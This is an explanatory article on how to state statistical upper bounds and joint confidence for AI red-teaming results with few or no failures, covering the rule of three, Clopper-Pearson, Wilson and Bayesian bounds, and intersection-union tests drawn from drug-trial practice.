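# Stating joint statistical confidence that an AI model is safe across many red-teaming categories

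## What a red-team result with no failures means

Before releasing an AI model, developers red-team it by sending it requests designed to draw out harmful output and counting how often the requests succeed. They usually sort the requests by hazard category, such as self-harm or chemical weapons, and score each category separately. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons with 12 hazard categories and 1,000 test prompts in each. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages.

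Recent models refuse most of the requests in these tests, so many published scores are perfect or nearly perfect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests. Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 100% on 300 prompts asking for help with election abuses. How strong a conclusion such a score supports depends on what the developer counted, how many tests the score is based on, and whether the conclusion is about one category or all of them together.

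### Trials, failures and failure rates

The denominator of every such score is the number of trials. A trial is one independent test of the model, but evaluators differ on what counts as one test. In AILuminate it is a single prompt with a single reply. Anthropic also runs whole conversations, in which a second model plays a user who gradually steers towards a harmful goal, and a conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when an attacker adapts, the trial is the entire campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. Counting the probes separately inflates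 the denominator a hundredfold and makes a clean result look far stronger than it is.

The choice of trial can greatly change how safe a model appears in a category. On child safety, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100.00% of the single harmful prompts that Anthropic sent through its API. In multi-turn conversations on the same subject, also through the API, it behaved appropriately only 86% of the time (±4 points). The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different prompts and grading rules, but a reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that the category needed no further testing.

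A failure is a trial in which the grader, a person or another model, judges the model's response harmful. The AILuminate standard defines what counts as harmful in each category. A response about suicide may describe the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. A response that gives medical or legal advice fails if it lacks a disclaimer. Depending on the category, a failure may therefore be anything from a missing disclaimer to a method for making nerve gas.

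Graders disagree even on identical replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight automated graders from the research literature on the same outputs. Of 520 replies that Llama-3, an older open model, gave under attack, one grader counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. The grader that counted 1.9% missed 16 of the 26 replies that the annotator marked as harmful. With such a grader, a category can show no failures because the grader missed them.

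The failure rate is the probability of a failure per trial when trials are drawn in a stated way. Kaur points out that the rate depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as the model, so changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 1% failure rate on such prompts is compatible with a much lower rate among ordinary users and a higher one among attackers who use methods that the test left out.

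### Why zero failures is not a zero failure rate

Suppose that a model fails, on average, once in 1,000 prompts in some category, and that an evaluator draws 500 prompts independently. The model gets through each prompt without a failure with probability 0.999. It gets through all 500 with probability

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

So the evaluator sees no failures about 61% of the time, even though the model would produce around a thousand harmful replies to a million such prompts. The same calculation gives these results for other failure rates:

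| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 500 prompts | Expected failures in a million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 8.2% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.1% | 100 |
| zero | 100% | 0 |

A model that fails once in 100 prompts would be very unlikely to produce a clean record of this size, but one that fails once in 10,000 usually would, and an evaluator could hardly tell it from a model that never fails. Anthropic's election result is based on even fewer prompts. If each of the 300 counts as one trial, a model that complied once in 1,000 times would get the same perfect score about 74% of the time.

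Clean results can still be useful evidence, and Kaur argues against people who think they are worthless. Her example is a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model fails once in 100 prompts, and another is that it fails once in 200. A clean run shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of nearly 14, which is a larger shift than a single observed failure would produce. If both failure rates are ten times smaller, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, because the model would probably have passed under either hypothesis. A clean run is therefore informative when failures are common enough to expect some, and becomes less informative as they become rarer.

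A red-team result with no failures does not show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic warning about this to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The obvious estimate of the failure rate, failures divided by trials, is zero whether the evaluator ran ten trials or ten thousand. The textbook margin of error is then zero too, because its formula uses the observed failure rate. This is presumably why Anthropic's child-safety table gives a margin for one model's 99.95% (±0.05%) but none for Claude Opus 5's 100.00%. The missing margin can look like certainty, but the formula cannot give a useful margin when there are no failures.

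Rounding can also hide a few failures. An observed failure rate below 0.5% appears as 0.00 when rounded to two decimals, so a table entry of 0.00 could mean two failures in 500 prompts. OpenAI amended its system card six days after publication to state that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Upper bounds and confidence levels

Instead of just reporting zero failures, an evaluator can report an upper bound, a computed limit that lies at or above the true failure rate with a stated confidence. For no failures in 520 prompts, Kaur gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. For 500 prompts, the bound is just under 0.6%, and the rule of three, a mental shortcut, gives nearly the same figure. The reasoning is the same as for the table above. If the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of evaluations would find no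 failures, so the evaluator rejects those higher rates. Any lower rate, including zero, is still possible. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

Most people misinterpret the 95%, which is the confidence level and describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh prompts and computed a bound from the count they got each time, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. Any particular bound, once computed, is either below the true rate or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the percentage applies to a long sequence of intervals and not to any single one.

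Suppose 1,000 different models all have a true failure rate of 0.7%, and a developer tests each on 500 prompts. About 30 of them will pass without a failure, and each of these will get a false upper bound of just under 0.6%. The other 970 or so will fail at least once, which is enough to raise their bounds above 0.7%, so their bounds will be true. The procedure is right for about 97% of the models, which meets its stated confidence level, but it is wrong for every model that had no failures. If the developer's risk limit were 0.6%, declaring any of those 30 models within the limit would be a false assurance.

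Now suppose all 1,000 models have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 instead. About 951 pass with no failures and get the same bound, which is true for all of them. The clean record, the arithmetic and the 95% are the same as before, even though the population of tested models is different. Because the 95% doesn't take that population into account, it can't be the probability that a particular model with a clean record fails less than 0.6% of the time. Greenland and colleagues note that computing that probability requires a further assumption, a prior distribution, which here would describe how likely the various failure rates were before the test.

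Experience with statistics does little to prevent this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In the best-known study of confidence intervals, Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, including that the true value lies in the interval with 95% probability. The study's answer key marked all six as false. About 2% of the participants rejected all six, and those with more experience did no better than the rest. Other researchers have since disputed parts of that questionnaire, but later surveys found similar difficulties.

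### Twelve categories at once

All the methods below use the same invented example. A developer tests a model in 12 hazard categories with 500 independent prompts in each, 6,000 in all. Independent means that once a category's failure rate is known, the outcome on one prompt doesn't help predict the outcome on another. The model answers each prompt once, and we assume for now that the grader makes no errors. Ten categories have no failures, one has a single failure and one has three. In a variant of the example, all 12 categories have no failures.

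| | Main data set | All-clean variant |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with no failures | 10 | 12 |
| Categories with 1 failure (0.2% observed) | 1 | 0 |
| Categories with 3 failures (0.6% observed) | 1 | 0 |
| Total failures in 6,000 prompts | 4 | 0 |

The category with one failure may be no worse than the categories with none. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts shows no failures in about 61% of 500-prompt tests and exactly one in about 30%, so two categories with the same underlying failure rate will often appear on different rows of this table.

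The developer can compute a valid 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each of the twelve categories. Together, these bounds don't support a claim, made with 95% confidence, that all twelve hold, though a reader of a safety table will naturally take them that way. Each bound may be false in up to 5% of evaluations. If the errors in different categories arise independently and each reaches that 5%, all twelve bounds are true together in only 0.95^12, or about 54%, of evaluations. The problem is smaller when the true failure rates are more favorable, but it remains. For example, if every category had a failure rate of 0.7%, each bound would be false about 3% of the time, and at least one of the twelve about 30% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also makes the point that separate 95% bounds do not add up to a joint 95% guarantee,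 in its case for software that reads financial documents, where amounts, currencies and account identifiers must each pass their own check.

The developer needs a joint claim, which is one statement about all the categories with one confidence level for the whole. No single correction produces it, because the same record can be strong evidence for one joint claim and weak evidence for another. In the all-clean variant, the model gets through all 6,000 prompts, 500 in each of the 12 categories, without a failure. A model that failed once in 1,000 prompts in every category would do this in only about one in 400 evaluations. A model that failed at that rate in one category and never in the other eleven would do it 61% of the time, the same as if the developer had tested that category alone. The 5,500 clean prompts in the other categories therefore add a great deal of evidence for a claim about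 failures summed over all the categories. They add none for the claim that this one category is within some limit, so they can't make up for its small number of prompts when the joint claim is that every category is within that limit.

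## Bounding the failure rate in one category

Any joint claim about several categories starts from what the tests show about each one, and the arithmetic is simplest for a clean category. Call the failure rate *p* and the number of independent prompts *n*. The model gets through all *n* prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has dropped to exactly 5%:

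(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 500 prompts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.00597, or about 0.60%. The formula would give too low a bound for rewordings of a single request, because they carry less information than the same number of independent requests.

### The rule of three

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 2.996/n. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials at about 3/n. For 500 prompts, the rule gives 0.600% and the exact formula gives 0.597%. Both approximations err upwards, so the rule never makes a model look safer than the exact formula does. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend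 the rule for more than 30 trials, but even with 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

The numerator is 3 at 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* gives the general form, −ln(α)/n, where α is the share of evaluations in which the evaluator is willing to be wrong. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so the same 500 clean prompts support bounds of 0.46% and 0.92%, respectively.

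Most writers trace the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, although *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by Louis. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk. That is twelve times the standard agent's risk, so these results can't show that the new agent is even as safe as the standard one.

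Eypasch and colleagues gave this warning to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications for new keyhole operations. They applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single such series, and asked doctors to think of the upper bound whenever they read a complication rate of zero. They also warned against reading a high bound as a sign of danger. A red-teaming category with 100 clean prompts has a bound of 3%, five times the bound for a category with 500, because the developer tested it less, but the model may be just as safe in both.

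People also misuse the rule to predict counts. After 500 clean prompts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model would average at most three failures per 500 prompts. The next 500 prompts could still produce more than three failures, since a count varies around its average. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) calculates that an evaluator can have only 87.5% to 93.75% confidence of at most three failures in the next batch, and suggests a rule of four for such predictions.

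### One or more failures

The same reasoning works after a few failures. For a category with *x* failures, the evaluator finds the rate at which *x* or fewer failures would occur in exactly 5% of evaluations. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. With one failure in 500 prompts, the equation has two terms, for no failures and for exactly one:

(1 − p)^500 + 500 × p × (1 − p)^499 = 0.05.

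The solution is 0.945%. A model with that failure rate would have no failures in 0.9% of evaluations and exactly one failure in 4.1%, which add up to 5%.

There is no simple formula for the solution when *x* is above zero, but a spreadsheet can find it as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. (Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) There is also a shortcut like the rule of three. When failures are rare and prompts are many, the number of failures nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count, λ = n × p. The equation becomes

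e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + … + λ^x / x!) = 0.05,

and its solutions are the same for every large *n*. An evaluator can look them up once and divide by the number of prompts.

| Failures observed | Multiplier | Multiplier divided by 500 | Exact bound for 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1.55% | 1.54% |

In the running example, the upper bound is 0.60% for each of the ten clean categories, 0.95% for the category with one failure, and 1.54% for the category with three. The bounds differ proportionally less than the observed rates of 0%, 0.2% and 0.6%, and the bound for three failures is only about two and a half times the bound for none. The first failure adds 1.74 to the multiplier, so if a developer's risk limit lies between 0.60% and 0.95%, a single failure is enough to prevent them from claiming that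 the category meets it.

The Clopper-Pearson bound holds in at least 95% of evaluations, whatever the true failure rate is. It often holds in more than 95%, because the number of failures must be a whole number. With 500 prompts, the lowest possible bound is 0.597%, so the bound always holds for a model whose true failure rate is below that. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the two-sided version "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on the guarantee.

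### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The bounds so far are one-sided, so the whole 5% allowance for error covers the possibility that the true rate is higher than the bound. Most statistical software defaults to a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% equally, with 2.5% for the lower limit and 2.5% for the upper. After n prompts with no failures, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. For 500 prompts, the two-sided upper limit is 0.74% and the one-sided bound is 0.60%, although both are labeled "95%".

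With no failures, the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is zero. The true rate can't be below zero, so the 2.5% set aside for that error goes unused. *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, part of GraphPad's guide to its statistics software, points out that the 95% interval gives 97.5% confidence in this case. A developer who wants to claim only that a rate is below some limit can use the one-sided 95% bound. If the software offers only two-sided intervals, the upper end of a 90% interval is the same number. Comparing two developers' bounds requires knowing which kind each used, because the choice alone changes the bound for a category with no failures by almost a quarter.

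### Why "plus or minus" fails near zero

Evaluators of language models more often report a rate plus or minus a margin of error. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where *r* is the observed failure rate. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. When there are no failures, the margin is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (Jovanovic and Zalenski, 1997) noted the same problem in medical studies, where researchers who saw no adverse events commonly reported no interval.

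The formula is also inaccurate just above zero. One failure in 500 prompts gives 0.2% ± 0.39%, an interval from −0.19% to 0.59%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper limit is slightly below the exact one-sided bound for a category with no failures. The lower limit stays negative through three failures, where the interval is −0.08% to 1.28%. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible values but doesn't correct the upper limit, which is the one that matters for a safety claim. The exact two-sided upper limits are 1.11% for one failure and 1.74% for three.

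The interval's coverage, the share of repeated evaluations in which it contains the true rate, can be far below 95%. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 prompts, about 61% of 500-prompt evaluations will find no failures. The "95%" interval is then the single point zero, which misses the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 39%. Brown and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of trials, coverage approaches zero as the true rate approaches zero.

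Adding prompts does not always improve coverage. For a true failure rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate that coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592 trials, the upper limit for exactly one failure falls just below 0.5%, so every evaluation that finds one failure produces an interval that excludes the true rate. The textbook remedy is to require an expected count of at least five or ten failures. An evaluator can't check this without knowing the true rate, and Brown and colleagues show that even with an expected count of five, coverage can fall to 87.5% or below in large samples. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a category would need 5,000 prompts for the expected count to reach five.

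Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, applied this criticism to language-model evaluation, where specialized benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions. On a 20-question test of tool use, they found that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), either shrank to zero width or extended outside the range from 0 to 100%. To measure how often such intervals are wrong, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each rate, with 200 at each size. They repeated the simulation five times. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with fewer questions.

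Bootstrap intervals, which an evaluator gets by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed poorly. They can't give a useful bound when no failures were observed, because resampling 500 successes always produces 500 successes.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works when its assumptions hold. They still argue against keeping it, because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and better methods are as easy to use and no worse on large samples. This seems right, and their figures probably understate the problem for red-teaming. They drew true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so only about one simulated model in 100 had a failure rate below 1%, where most safety results lie. A drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with the drop to 39% for a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts. The "few hundred datapoints" in their full title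 also shouldn't reassure a developer with 500 prompts per category, because the formula's accuracy for rare failures depends on the expected number of failures, which may be less than one in the running example.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method, from 1927, still uses the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate rate *p* instead of from the observed rate. The interval contains every *p* for which the observed rate is within the allowed number of standard errors of *p*. Because the standard error is above zero for any *p* between 0 and 1, the interval can't shrink to a single point. With no failures, its upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

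*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in language-model output, reports Wilson intervals for failure rates. When a model failed on all 180 prompts, the interval ran from 97.9% to 100%, whereas the usual formula would have given 100% with no margin of error.

Wilson's interval is an approximation, and its one-sided version is slightly too optimistic when no failures are observed. For 500 prompts without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.54% on the failure rate. A model with a true rate of 0.55% would pass all 500 prompts in 6.3% of evaluations, and the bound would then be too low. Its coverage at that rate is therefore just under 94% rather than the claimed 95%.

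A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the failure rate. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the test results to give a posterior distribution, and the upper bound is the rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it. Unlike a confidence bound, the result is a probability statement about this particular model, though it depends on the prior. The prior is usually a beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* are roughly equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials. After *x* failures in *n* prompts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*.

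The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It gives exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with one more clean prompt, so the two are almost indistinguishable here. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) puts more weight near 0 and 100%. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whether they work with the rate itself or with some transformation of it, such as the odds. Both are meant to add little information of their own. These are the one-sided 95% bounds for 500 prompts:

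| Method | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.54% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.60% | 0.94% | 1.54% |
| Wilson | 0.54% | 0.89% | 1.49% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.38% | 0.78% | 1.40% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.53% | 1.17% |

With three failures, the choice between the two priors changes the bound by about a tenth. With no failures, the uniform prior's bound is more than one and a half times the Jeffreys bound. The Jeffreys bound can also mislead when used as a confidence bound. A model with a true failure rate of 0.4% would pass all 500 prompts in 13% of evaluations, and each time the bound would be 0.38%, which is below the true rate. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples, but because of this weakness near zero, they replace its upper limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit when there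 are no failures.

Winkler and colleagues show how large this sensitivity can be. For the 167 patients, they tried a range of seemingly neutral priors by shrinking *a* and *b* together from 1 towards 0, and the 95% limit fell from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that no prior is really uninformative when no events have occurred. They also object that symmetric priors give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent. That assumption would be just as implausible for a recent model that refuses nearly everything.

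Their alternative is to use existing knowledge. They took a prior centered on the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. A red-team evaluator could do the same with results from an earlier model. For example, a prior with a = 1 and b = 1,000 has an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. After 500 clean prompts, the limit is 0.20%, the same as the exact bound for 1,500 clean prompts. Two thirds of the apparent evidence would then come from the assumption that the new model resembles the old one. That may be a reasonable belief inside the company, but it is a weak basis for a public claim, because the test is partly meant to detect changes in the new model's behavior.

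Winkler and colleagues have a better argument against putting a cautious bound into further calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule of three for the false-positive rate, they got a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. When they used the average of their posterior distribution, they got 5.3%. The rule of three gave a higher false-positive rate, which made the disorder look less likely. A developer would make a similar mistake by using an upper bound as the failure rate of its old model, because that would make the new model look better by comparison. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that the pessimism in such bounds compounds when people combine them.

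For a developer who wants to claim that a category is within a risk limit, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the best choice. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that exact intervals reach their stated confidence for every true rate, while shorter approximate ones reach it on average and may miss it for some rates. An average over all possible rates is of little use to a developer whose models all have rates near zero. The exact guarantee also takes fairly little extra testing here, since the developer would need about 55 more clean prompts on top of the 500 to bring the exact bound for a clean category down to Wilson's 0.54%.

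## Choosing the joint claim, with the rules used in drug trials

The separate 95% upper bounds in the running example range from 0.60% for the categories with no failures to 1.54% for the category with three. Before combining these bounds into a joint claim, a developer must decide what the claim should say. Some claims need stricter bounds in each category and others don't, so the choice can determine whether 500 prompts per category are enough.

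### Four claims from one record

Write p₁, …, p₁₂ for the true failure rates in the 12 categories and U₁, …, U₁₂ for their upper bounds. The developer could make at least four joint claims:

| Claim | In symbols | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Every category is below its own bound | pᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every i | Which uses of the model are acceptable, and which categories need more work |
| The worst category is below a limit | max pᵢ ≤ L | Whether to release the model |
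| The clean categories are below a limit | pᵢ ≤ L for every clean i | Which categories can do without extra safeguards |
| The total rate is below a limit | p₁ + … + p₁₂ ≤ T | How many harmful replies to plan for |

Bounds for every category are the most useful thing to publish when the developer doesn't know who will rely on them. A school choosing a homework tutor may care a lot about self-harm and very little about chemical weapons, so it needs bounds for the categories that matter to it. Claiming that all twelve bounds are true is also the most demanding claim, because limits on the worst category and on the total follow from it.

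A claim about the worst category fits a release rule such as "no category may fail more than once in 100 prompts". The limit can differ between categories. A developer would presumably set a much lower limit for methods of making nerve gas than for medical advice without a disclaimer.

The clean-category claim needs a correction for selection, because the test results determine which categories it covers. It is tempting because it leaves out the categories with bad results.

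The total rate helps with planning, for example when a company decides how many people should review flagged conversations, but it can hide a dangerous category. A model that fails on 2% of prompts in one category and never in the others has an average rate of 0.17%. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts in every category has an average three times as high, but only this second model satisfies the release rule of at most one failure in 100 prompts in each category.

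How much a clean record supports can depend heavily on the claim. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps to finish a dangerous task. Evaluators start the agent ten times at each step, and it never completes the step. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 single-step attempts, if every failed attempt sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

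### One endpoint or all of them

Drug regulators have dealt with the same choice for decades. A clinical trial often measures several outcomes, or endpoints, and the sponsor has to say beforehand which of them the drug must improve. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains how the US regulator treats the different options. The agency's main concern is the Type I error, concluding that a drug works when it doesn't. For a single endpoint, it usually accepts a 2.5% chance of this error.

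Sometimes success on any one endpoint is enough. The FDA's example is a burn treatment that might either close wounds faster or reduce scarring. A useless drug then has two chances to look effective. If the endpoints are independent and the sponsor tests each at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false success is about 5%. With three endpoints it is about 7%, and with ten about 22%. The sponsor therefore has to divide the 2.5% among the endpoints or use another method that keeps the overall chance of a false success at 2.5%.

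For other diseases, a drug must succeed on every endpoint, and the FDA calls these co-primary endpoints. A migraine trial, for example, can require the drug to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light, within two hours. The sponsor can test each endpoint at the full 2.5% significance level. A drug that relieves pain but not nausea passes only if the nausea test gives a false positive, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, and a drug that relieves neither passes only if both tests do. The European regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) gives the same rule and explains that the sponsor has no opportunity "to select the most favourable result".

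Requiring a drug to succeed on every endpoint reduces a trial's power, so good drugs fail more often. If a trial has an 80% chance of showing each of two independent benefits, it has only a 64% chance of showing both. For this reason, the FDA advises caution about using more than two co-primary endpoints. A red-team evaluation that requires a model to pass all twelve categories has twelve co-primary endpoints. If a safe model had an independent 80% chance of passing each category, it would pass them all only about 7% of the time.

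Some statisticians have suggested compensating for this by relaxing each test, for example from 5% to 6% or 7%. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each endpoint, and all of them are critical. The red-teaming equivalent would be to use 90% bounds instead of 95% in each category because all twelve have to pass. That would lower the bound for the category with three failures from 1.54% to about 1.3%, but a model with one bad category could then pass in up to 10% of evaluations.

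A sponsor can also merge several outcomes into a composite endpoint, such as the first heart attack, stroke or death. A single test on the composite needs no correction, and merging helps when each event is too rare to study separately. But the FDA warns that a composite can mislead when its components differ in importance and the drug mostly affects the least serious one. It cites a kidney-disease trial in which 52% of first events were a doubling of a blood marker, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. The closest equivalent in red-teaming is the total failure rate, which has the same drawback. In the running example, three of the four failures come from one category, and a reader who saw only the total would not know whether that category was chemical weapons or missing disclaimers.

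### The intersection-union test

The rule for co-primary endpoints is older than either guideline and also applies outside medicine. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, derived it for a buyer inspecting goods. His example was upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colorfastness and flammability, among others. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Berger wrote that he could not find this simple procedure in the literature.

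Statisticians now call it the intersection-union test. The union is the set of unacceptable products, which miss at least one standard. The buyer accepts only products in the intersection, meaning those that pass every test.

For a red-team evaluation, let a category pass if its 95% upper bound is at or below its limit. The developer declares the model within the limits only if all twelve categories pass. The proof that this gives false assurance in at most 5% of evaluations takes a few lines. Suppose that the model is over the limit in at least one category, and call that category *j*. The declaration requires every category to pass, including *j*, so

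P(all twelve pass) ≤ P(category j passes) ≤ 5%.

The first inequality holds because an event can't be more likely than one of the conditions it requires. The second follows from the guarantee for a single category. That category's true rate is above the limit, so it can pass only if its upper bound is below its true rate, which happens in at most 5% of evaluations.

The proof doesn't require the categories to be independent of each other. This matters in red-teaming because evaluators often use the same jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals, in every category, so the results tend to rise and fall together. Berger made the same point about fabric, where a realistic joint model of nine related measurements would be very hard to write down, but testing each one would be fairly easy. The prompts within a category still have to be independent, because the bound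 for that category assumes it.

Berger showed that each category's test must be just as strict when a model has to pass all twelve as when it is tested on one. The buyer is most likely to accept a bad product when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. Suppose the limit is 0.6% in every category, so that a category with 500 prompts passes only if it has no failures. A model that fails just over 0.6% of the time in one category and never in the others passes 4.9% of evaluations, almost the full 5% allowed, because only that one category's test can stop it. If two categories have that failure rate and their results are independent, the model passes only 0.24% of evaluations.

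Berger also considered the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting acceptable goods. He used a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under further conditions, no other test accepts good products more often if it gives the buyer the same protection and never rejects a product for having better measurements. The theorem assumes continuous measurements, so it doesn't strictly cover counts of failures. But it suggests that the lost power comes mostly from the claim itself, and that a developer is unlikely to recover much of it with a better test.

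By the same reasoning, a developer can make a partial claim if it ranks the categories before testing. EMEA's guideline describes this for trials where one benefit matters most, such as fewer deaths after a heart attack, and others rank below it, such as fewer other serious events. The sponsor tests the endpoints in order, each at the full significance level, and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed. A developer with a limit of 1% could rank the categories by severity and go down the list in the same way. If the category with three failures is seventh, the developer can claim that the first six are all within the limit. The claim is false only if the highest-ranked category that is truly over the limit passes its test, so the chance of a false claim is again at most 5%. The developer can't claim anything about the five categories below the seventh, even if they are all clean.

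### The worst-category bound

A developer can calculate the lowest limit the results support instead of fixing one in advance. This limit is the largest of the twelve separate 95% bounds.

To see why, let *j* now be the category with the highest true failure rate. The developer doesn't know which category this is, but it depends only on the model and the way of drawing prompts, and stays the same however the test turns out. Its own bound is therefore an ordinary 95% bound, and Uⱼ ≥ pⱼ in at least 95% of evaluations. The largest bound can't be smaller than Uⱼ, so in all of those evaluations

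max Uᵢ ≥ Uⱼ ≥ pⱼ = max pᵢ.

The largest bound thus covers the highest true failure rate with at least 95% confidence. This requires no correction for the number of categories and doesn't assume they are independent. In the running example, the category with three failures has the largest bound, 1.54%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that no category has a failure rate above this. In the all-clean variant, the largest bound is 0.60%, the same as if the developer had tested only one category.

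The worst-category bound is consistent with the earlier finding that twelve separate 95% bounds can all be true together in as few as 54% of evaluations, because one category's own bound can be false while the largest bound is true. Both approaches give every category a bound of 0.60% in the all-clean variant, but they differ when the results are mixed. Suppose every category has a true failure rate of 0.6%, slightly above the lowest possible bound of 0.597%. Each category has about a 5% chance of being clean, so in about 45% of evaluations at least one is clean and its own bound is false. The largest bound is still true in nearly all of these evaluations, because at least one other category will almost certainly have failures and therefore a higher bound. The worst-category bound is false only if all twelve categories are clean at once, which practically never happens if they are independent.

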